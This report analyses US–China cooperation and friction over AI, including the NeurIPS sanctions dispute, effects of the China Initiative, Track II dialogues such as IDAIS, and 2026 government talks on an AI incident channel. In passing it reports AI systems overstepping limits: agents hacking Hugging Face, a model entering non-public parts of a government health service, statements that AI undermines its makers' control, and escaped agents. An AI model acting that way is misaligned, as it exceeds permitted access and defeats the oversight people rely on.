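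NASA has used the exception, though rarely. It exchanged data with China about the Chang'e 4 probe's landing on the far side of the Moon in 2019, and in 2023 it allowed researchers with NASA grants to apply for Chinese lunar samples. Each time it had to notify Congress first, which is practical for a mission that takes years to plan but poorly suited to two laboratories comparing test results in the same week.

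An AI clause similar to the Wolf Amendment would bind CAISI and other federal bodies. Private companies do most frontier AI research, so the clause would affect that research much less than the Wolf Amendment affects space science.

### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

Sanctions law is separate from export law and affects publication more directly. The US Treasury keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals, people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. The parent foundation of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, is in San Diego, so these rules apply to it. According to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the foundation reads the law as forbidding it to provide "services" to anyone on the list, and counts peer review, editing and publishing as services.

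On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to the wrong tool, a Treasury search page that also covers milder restrictions. Huawei and SenseTime, for example, are on a Treasury list that bars Americans from investing in them but does not stop anyone from reviewing their papers. Authors who followed the link concluded that NeurIPS had banned these companies. The conference apologised on 27 March, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and said that it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. Even the corrected eligibility page wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department.

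The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, had already said that the policy "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Yicai Global, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). CAST had also stopped taking applications for travel funding to the conference and said that it would no longer recognise papers accepted there in 2026 (The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026). Senior researchers had resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation had urged members to disengage unless the rule changed (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026).

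The rule changed, but CAST kept its position. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes a Chinese scientist and former NeurIPS area chair who said many of his peers would not submit papers for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home. CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss making those conferences more competitive. The American error lasted four days, and most of the long-term damage came from the Chinese response. It is unclear how many papers NeurIPS lost. Some Chinese scientists stayed involved, including a Peking University researcher who is helping to organise the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026.

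In a similar case in May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large American-based professional body, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the company was added to the Entity List. It reversed the decision within days, once the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In 2013, 2019 and 2026, the organisers were stricter than the law required, which suggests that the text of a rule doesn't reliably show how much contact it will prevent.

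### The China Initiative and its effect on scientists

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by late 2021. Many of the academics were charged with hiding ties to China rather than with theft.

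*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, analysed a survey of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities, carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. These figures may be somewhat high, because an advocacy group ran the survey and worried people had more reason to answer. There was also no earlier round to compare them with.

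Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) measured how scientists' output changed after a parallel campaign began in 2018, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) started investigating grant holders' foreign ties. They used the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had previously worked with people in China with those who had worked with people in other countries. After 2018, the scientists who had worked with people in China became less productive relative to the others, particularly when papers were weighted by their impact. The comparison is fairly strong because both groups depended on foreign partners and lived through the pandemic. It cannot fully rule out the pandemic as a cause, though, because China's borders stayed closed for longer than most.

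Most scientists with Chinese collaborators were never investigated, so the effect must come largely from caution. Robert Flynn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), using CVs and publication records. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the country fell by 2–6%. These changes are harder to attribute to Covid-19 because they came before it.

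They also found that scientists in China cited American work much less than before, while American scientists cited Chinese work about as often. Anyone in China could still download the American papers, so export rules can't explain the drop. Lost personal contact may be part of the reason, since people tend to cite those they know. Chinese researchers also had more good work at home to cite.

The damage extended to China. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2023 that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before 2018 later published papers of lower average quality, with less distinguished co-authors, and moved away from American partners. The effect was stronger for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. AI safety is arguably such a field, but none of these studies examined it, and the NIH funds medicine and biology.

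### Counting joint AI papers

Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though growth had slowed to 2.1% in the last year. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that collaboration between the two countries in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. She describes two clusters forming, one around each country.

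In a more recent count, Wired magazine found that 141 of 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations, which suggests a lower number than Wired found. He also said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university, and counts of papers do not include talks.

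Several things besides securitization could produce this pattern. The peak Zhang reports came just before the pandemic, which closed laboratories and kept most foreigners out of China until January 2023. It also came a year after the China Initiative began, so the timing fits either explanation. American companies have published less about their best models, which leaves fewer potential co-authors, whatever their views on China.

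Growth in China's research output can lower the share of its papers written with Americans even if the number of joint papers stays the same. If Chinese scientists write 1,000 of their 10,000 papers with Americans, the share is 10%. If they then double their output and still write 1,000 with Americans, it falls to 5%. Chinese output has grown on this scale. Authors based in China led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double their share in 2020. A fall in the number of joint papers would be better evidence of lost contact, and at NeurIPS that number has not fallen.

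Part of the decline in collaboration may come from scientists who gave up a second affiliation but kept working with the same colleagues. Before 2018, some scientists held posts in both the United States and China, and a paper by just one of them could count as a collaboration. Once prosecutors began charging people over undisclosed Chinese posts, these scientists had good reason to give up the second post.

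Counts of joint papers rarely treat safety separately. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research. About 40% of those safety papers had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. If safety also made up 2% of the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025, about three of them were on safety. The true number is probably higher, since safety research has grown quickly and does well at such conferences. But even ten would be too few to show a trend, because the count could halve if two laboratories stopped working together or double with one new grant.

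## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

By September 2026 the American and Chinese governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI, as Xiao noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Experts from the two countries continued to meet. Americans do not need a licence to discuss published work with Chinese colleagues, and organisers can hold meetings in a third country if American visas are a problem.

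### From invitation to briefing

Each side of a Track II dialogue normally has a host institution that raises money, agrees on an agenda with its counterpart and picks a delegation. In October 2025, for example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy. Former officials, academics and people from think tanks and industry met in Beijing for four days. On the third day, President Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. The hosts published a list of delegates and a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025), but kept the discussions off the record.

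Guest and colleagues recommend a version of the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Organisers can also keep the guest list secret. Secrecy makes it easier for nervous participants to attend but gives outsiders less reason to take the result seriously, so one compromise is to publish only some of the names. They also suggest meeting in neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, and splitting into small groups when the full meeting is stuck.

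DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of one series of talks, on military AI. In one exercise involving two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, an algorithm fails and one country's weapon hits the other's plane, killing the pilot. The players quickly saw that in a tense moment neither country would believe it was an accident. A military could hope to prove it only if it had tested the weapon carefully and been open about its testing. One of the Americans, a former senior official, said the exercise showed the Chinese side that broad principles were not enough. The group then worked on guidelines for testing such weapons and investigating accidents.

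Much of the work was about terminology. The Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, said the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both published their definitions.

Results reach governments mainly through the participants' contacts. The American team met Pentagon officials before flying to Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. Former officials also brief their old colleagues informally, and hope that the Chinese participants do the same. One anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that without such dialogues AI probably would not have been on the list of results from the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023. This is plausible, since officials rarely propose subjects to their leaders that nobody has prepared, but the participant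 has a stake in the claim and nobody can check what the summit would have produced otherwise.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have hosted the best-documented series of talks since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 rounds by June 2026. The delegations have included nearly 40 experts, and the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private foundations, paid for the talks, according to China Focus.

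The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, which the hosts published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It prints the American and Chinese definitions side by side, so readers can see where they differ and neither group has to adopt the other's. This is useful for a word as broad as *anquan*. Tsinghua's researchers count three reports on terminology in all, as well as reports that each group wrote on its own.

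Two American participants described the talks in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). R. David Edelman said that they rest on mutual interest, not trust. Officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies, so outsiders can work out an idea for them, and either government can disown it if it goes badly. He had heard Chinese counterparts worry that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, and say that the technology was moving faster than their own government could follow. Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, said that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing and others a great deal. Neither man credited the talks with a particular policy. They mostly described a better understanding of the other side, as one would expect from talks without negotiating power.

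China Focus argues that this kind of cooperation survived partly because of how it is funded. Climate cooperation relied on leaders and their envoys, and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The AI dialogue needed no government budget or political sponsor. This explains why Washington did not end it, but is less useful for explaining why Beijing let it continue. Tsinghua is a state university, and its scholars could hardly have met former American officials for seven years if the Chinese government had objected.

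The talks have survived, but they may also have become less frequent. China Focus gives a total of 12 rounds and cites documents from 2024. If that was the total in 2024, the hosts had been holding more than two rounds a year and have since held about one a year. A slowdown would not necessarily have a political cause, since video calls during the pandemic may have made the earlier rounds easier to arrange.

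### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists have their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, started it in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, and moved towards independence in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Its chief executive, Fynn Heide, co-wrote Guest and colleagues' guide for organisers.

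Each meeting has ended with a joint statement:

| Meeting | Main message |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should build AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or enable weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good, and states should prepare together for emergencies |
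| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already show that they can and do undermine their makers' control |
| London, 2026 | States should act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The later statements are more specific about what should happen. In Venice the scientists proposed that developers show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the Beijing red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which printed the text, suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. The London statement warns that within a year, people with minimal technical skill and no state backing will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only governments can manage now (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)).

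The scientists have had good access to Chinese officials. In Beijing they spent the first day on technical and policy discussions and agreed on a statement, then presented it to senior officials and company heads on the second. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. This account comes from the organisers, and enthusiasm at a private meeting is not a commitment. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai. The organisers describe no such session with American officials, and none of the five meetings took place in the United States.

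### How many dialogues there are

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that keeps a database of unofficial talks, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, two of which focused on frontier AI safety. By comparison, the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects (Concordia AI, *The State of AI Safety in China*, 2024). Eight months later, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) reported that the number of AI dialogues had increased. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reported in September 2026 that Concordia AI now counted 12.

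A rise from eight to 12 would be a 50% increase during a period when the governments were not talking. But the two figures may not be comparable, because the earlier count included Track 1.5 dialogues, while Kimmel calls all 12 "Track IIs" and does not say what period they cover. If 12 is a running total, it could include series that have since ended. Still, the counts give no evidence of a decline. Some talks that included officials also continued. In August 2026, Chinese government agencies, think tanks and the Asia Society held the third round of a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing, with AI on the agenda (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)).

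### Who comes and what they discuss

The talks could become narrower even if their number held steady. Concordia AI found in 2024 that most participants were foreign policy and military experts, with few scientists, company staff or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. Xu and Sun (2024) made the same complaint a few weeks later in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, arguing that without engineers a discussion of safety turns into one about geopolitics. Their paper is not independent confirmation, because it lists a Concordia AI article among its sources.

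IDAIS partly fills that gap. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the statements from Venice and Shanghai, and senior people from the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and StepFun have each signed at least one. But nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the first four statements. People from these companies may have attended without signing, since a company may not want its name on a call for red lines.

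People from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) signed each of the first three statements, and three of them signed the one from Beijing. BAAI was added to the Entity List in March 2025, and nobody from it signed in Shanghai that July. The listing did not prohibit such contact, and the organisers had different Chinese partners in Shanghai, which may fully explain the absence. But the absence is also what one would expect if the listing had made people cautious.

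The topics each side raises seem to depend on its government's priorities. Geopolitechs gives a first-hand account of Track II exchanges in which the Chinese side mostly wanted to discuss practical matters such as American chip restrictions, content rules and model registration. The Americans worried about catastrophic risks and AI agents that escape control, and a few suggested that both countries build a shutdown mechanism into their most advanced systems. Some Chinese participants asked why a country without a basic federal law on AI should lead the conversation on safety.

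Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) judges that Chinese authorities are unlikely to accept proposals about loss of control and more likely to support work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. The IDAIS statements moved in that direction, from deceptive AI in 2025 to cyberattacks and biological misuse in 2026. This shift looks more like a choice of subjects that officials might act on than a ban on the others, because the London statement still mentions loss of control and Xiao includes it among the subjects that Track II groups discuss.

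None of these talks goes very deep technically, and the groups mostly produce definitions, principles and warnings. A broader conference in Singapore came closer to laboratory work. In 2025, 88 signatories from 11 countries endorsed its list of priorities for safety research, and scientists revised the list after a second conference in May 2026 (Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)). Researchers in Shanghai can learn from such a list which problems foreign colleagues consider urgent, but not which methods those colleagues recently tried and abandoned. Talks of this kind can't replace the visits and joint projects that border and research rules discourage, even if the talks themselves have not been curtailed.

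### Two circles in Washington

China Focus argues that the Americans at these dialogues and the people who advise Congress on AI strategy mostly move in separate professional circles. Private foundations concerned with AI safety pay for the dialogues, while think tanks with government contracts and donors close to the defence industry concentrate on keeping America's lead. The essay's best example is the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary. The essay says the glossary is more precise than anything the US government has published on AI terms, but that there is no procedure for passing its definitions to the standards writers at NIST.

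The essay does not measure how separate the two groups are, and there are obvious exceptions. Hass worked in the White House and Shanahan in the Pentagon, and the Thailand group briefed serving officials, though it did so under Biden. It may be more accurate to say that many participants know the officials of earlier administrations better than those of the present one.

In a small survey, Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials considered only two more likely than not to lead to useful talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the 13 respondents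 through his own contacts and referrals, so they cannot represent their professions, and the results do not show which group is right. The former officials have seen many agreements with China fail, while the Track II group knows more about what AI can do.

Participants who want to pass on a result also have to find the right official. According to the Asia Society, no single American institution is clearly in charge of model evaluation, release decisions and talks with China on reducing risk. Chinese participants' closer ties to the state may help their advice reach officials.

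### The nuclear laboratory exchange of the 1990s

American and Chinese scientists have been through something similar in nuclear security. In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began an exchange programme with their Chinese counterparts, including the academy that designs China's warheads. The scientists discussed how to verify arms control agreements and how to keep plutonium and enriched uranium from being lost or stolen, but they did not work together on weapons. In 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

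In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on America's most advanced warheads. It described scientific visits as one way China gathered information. The exchange ended in the aftermath. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade earlier that month had also caused bad feeling, but the Cox Report made contact between the laboratories very hard to defend in Washington.

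There was little evidence against the exchange itself. The best-known alleged theft, of data on the W-88 warhead, took place before the programme began. American intelligence agencies concluded that China had drawn on espionage, contact with foreign scientists, publications and its own research, and that nobody could determine how much each had contributed. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the press linked to the case, spent nine months in jail before the government dropped 58 of 59 charges. He pleaded guilty to the remaining charge, mishandling data, and the judge apologised to him.

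Some nuclear cooperation later resumed through other bodies, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. This was 17 years after a scandal about theft had stopped work that both countries wanted on preventing theft by third parties.

AI dialogues are harder for governments to shut down than the nuclear exchange was. Both governments owned the nuclear laboratories and could end the programme directly, whereas Brookings does not need permission from Congress to hold a meeting. But no politician in 1999 had to prove that secrets had leaked through the exchange, and a comparable report on the theft of AI models could frighten off company staff and private donors without proof that the dialogues had leaked anything.

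### The critics' case

One criticism is that the Chinese participants are not free to speak for themselves. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but warns that the Communist Party's aims for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. It also considers parts of China's official idea of AI safety unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The network that represents China in safety exchanges abroad includes institutes with direct government ties. An American therefore cannot be sure whether a Chinese colleague who praises red lines is expressing a personal view or delivering an official message.

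Guest and colleagues do not think this is a reason to exclude anyone. They advise organisers to make clear how little influence each participant has, so that nobody feels betrayed when a colleague's institution acts differently. Talking to people with state connections also has some value. An independent Chinese scholar might be franker but would be less able to carry a warning to a minister.

Others say that talks take the place of action. Kimmel describes a camp in Washington that thinks Beijing gives up very little in direct talks and benefits when they drag on. Either government can use a dialogue to look responsible while changing nothing. Kimmel replies that some risks still threaten both countries and are worth cooperating on. The objection also applies more to official negotiations than to Track II, because professors have little power to delay an export rule. Their meetings could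 still give the public a false impression of progress. Participants' claims of influence would be more convincing if they could point to a standard that both militaries had adopted.

The third worry is leaks. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems from unintentionally disclosing one's own side's capabilities. A careless remark about an unreleased model could do either. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind: "We actually want to impart information." That reasoning suits a message about accidental war, which is useful only if the other side hears it, but not a training method. Organisers therefore prefer conceptual subjects, even though safety researchers would gain most from technical depth.

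Defenders of the dialogues can also deepen Chinese distrust by how they promote them. China Focus urges Washington to regard such cooperation as "intelligence, not concession", because it is the main way American researchers learn how Chinese thinking on AI governance is changing. This argument may persuade sceptical senators, but Chinese officials can read it too, and some Chinese experts already suspect that joint safety work is a cover for collecting intelligence.

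## Government talks and the network of state testing bodies

Private experts can explore an idea for years, but only governments can promise to warn each other of an accident or order their laboratories to compare tests. American and Chinese officials have formally discussed AI twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and their presidents have made brief statements about it at summits. The United States also helped found a network of government testing bodies, which does not include China.

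### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American side. China's foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania.

According to Geopolitechs, the Americans mostly raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese had sent diplomats and general policy officials who did not seriously engage with frontier risks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society, however, says that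 generalists from the diplomatic service and the White House ran the American side too. These accounts can be reconciled, because Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy but did not come from bodies that test models.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a point both governments published. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it shortly before the Geneva meeting. The Lima statement covers the decision to launch but does not mention the software used to warn a president of an attack. That software could mislead a president who has full control over the decision. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would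 prefer that the two countries agree on red lines and detailed ways of assessing the risk, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### How the talks lapsed

No second round followed Geneva, and the talks seem to have lapsed without anyone deciding to end them. Asia Society says this happened because no institution with technical skill or authority over frontier models was responsible for them. The Biden administration's officials left in January 2025, and the State Department's envoy position ended. Geopolitechs adds that the new administration showed little interest in reviving the talks and spent most of the following year negotiating with China over chips and computing power.

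Chinese officials also had reasons to hesitate. Chinese policy analysts told Geopolitechs that it was hard to trust a safety proposal from a government while it was tightening chip controls. They also doubted that an American promise would outlast the president who made it.

Securitization therefore explains only part of the freeze. It produced the chip controls that the Chinese delegation protested in Geneva, but the administration that imposed them had also asked for the talks. The direct loss to research was small, because nothing suggests that either side brought unpublished safety work to Geneva. The larger loss was probably two years in which officials could have learned who their counterparts were and what each side meant by AI safety.

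### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 put AI back on the official agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the trade negotiations, expected talks on AI to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. On 20 September he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported in a single sentence at the end that the two teams had also discussed AI. Xi arrived in Washington three days after the meeting for a state visit.

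The two governments described each step differently:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments, with no details of its scope |
| New York, 20 September | Dialogue established; United States proposes a system for reporting AI incidents | First AI dialogue held, as part of the trade talks |
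| Washington, 25 September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November; a channel for "SI incidents" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November; a channel for "AI incidents" |

In May, Beijing treated the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society wrote its briefing, and the American account came from Bessent's television interviews. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, four days after Trump left, and spoke broadly of promoting AI's development and improving its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Chinese officials could therefore come to the talks expecting to discuss access to technology, while American officials wanted to discuss hackers.

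By September the American and Chinese texts had become nearly identical, apart from the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, prints them together. As Berkowitz reported, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House's term could cause confusion in an emergency, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A duty officer who took "SI incident" literally might conclude that none had ever happened.

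Trump's remarks were further from the agreement than the Chinese text was. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the president's public stance with his Treasury secretary's private diplomacy. The agreement did not directly contradict Trump, because a promise to talk and to report accidents does not limit what an American company may build. It also includes no way to check whether the other side keeps its word. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the UN Security Council for such checks that week.

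### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and favoured at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. The same article reports that Trump said that day he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Without a definition, neither government has anything to comply with, so the phrase is best read as a sign of interest.

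Bessent described a more specific result the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne. These are different commitments, because the first would prevent a ship's automatic gun from firing at an incoming missile without a person taking part, while the second probably would not, since shooting down one missile would hardly count as a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

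Even the narrower version goes beyond Lima, because it covers conventional weapons. But both governments included the Lima statement in their accounts of that meeting, while the best-known description of the Shenzhen understanding is an American minister's answer in a television interview.

### Whether the dialogue has met, and who runs it

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Neither side has published an agenda or a list of technical participants.

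It is less clear whether the second round took place. It was due in November, but as of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No public report of a meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Both texts promised only an "exchange", so either government could say that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen fulfilled the promise, even though it was not a working meeting between testers.

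Finance and trade officials have led the AI talks so far. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the Beijing summit, this made practical sense because the trade teams had met repeatedly and had a stable way of communicating. The analysis also predicted that their involvement would pull the talks towards trade questions such as export controls. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue may also end.

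Bessent's department also lacks the people for technical work. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that his small staff will have to coordinate many other agencies. CAISI has the most experience testing models. The nuclear security agency NNSA would be useful if the talks extend to weapons of mass destruction, and the State Department's arms control bureau has experience negotiating over accidents and escalation. In China, the ministries that regulate AI are separate from the commerce ministry, which has promised to follow up. Neither government has said publicly which of its testers, if any, will take part.

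### What counts as an incident

Bessent has described the incident channel in two ways. In September he spoke of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In November he said each side would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government has published a threshold for notification, named the staff who would answer, or said what the recipient should do.

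It is unclear whether two recent incidents would have required a call to Beijing. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, an American company whose model-sharing platform Chinese developers also use. A month earlier, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. In December, American companies disclosed a weakness in cryptography that Chinese banks may well use, but this was a discovery rather than an accident, and nobody has said that Washington used the channel.

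Openly released models raise a further problem. If a criminal gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to shut down American hospitals, the developer may know nothing about it, and Chinese officials may not regard the incident as involving their model. Yet Washington would most want a quick answer about this kind of attack.

Earlier crisis agreements were more precise. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no such shared criteria for AI, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

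Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel could be the first mechanism between the two countries designed specifically for AI crises. He thinks both countries would have to admit they are vulnerable but would not need strategic trust. The channel would need named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, also thinks it is feasible but questions whether anyone would use it. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Harjani adds that the arrangement leaves out the companies. A developer will usually know before its government that an agent has escaped, so a fast channel between governments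 would be of little use if the company took a week to report the escape.

The channel could still prevent a disaster without passing on any research. If one side warned that "this attack came from a faulty model, and we did not order it", the other side's engineers would learn nothing about how the model failed. The two sides also agreed at the Washington summit to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), which the incident channel resembles more than it does a scientific exchange.

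### Why rivals started talking again

Geopolitechs argues that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos may have changed Washington's mind. Anthropic previewed the model in early April 2026, and on 24 April a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. Amodei thought Chinese developers might be only six to twelve months behind. If American agencies kept such models from criminals but Chinese companies released equivalents, the criminals would use those instead. Reviewing only American models before release would also slow American companies while their Chinese rivals caught up. Both problems gave Washington a reason to want Chinese controls as well.

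The timing fits, and so does Bessent's stated aim in May of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, but Mythos cannot explain everything. Trump had accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing months before Anthropic showed the model to anyone, and some influential Chinese figures had already called for talks. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the government dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Mythos therefore probably mattered more in Washington, where interest had been low. In China it gave people who already favoured talks a vivid example, which one of the country's leading foreign policy think tanks used in May.

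Each side explains the other's interest in talks in a way that flatters itself. Bessent said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese state media and commentators quoted by Asia Times said that Washington feared it was losing its advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. These explanations contradict each other, and neither is needed to account for the talks, because a country can fear what a criminal might do with a stolen model whether it is ahead or behind.

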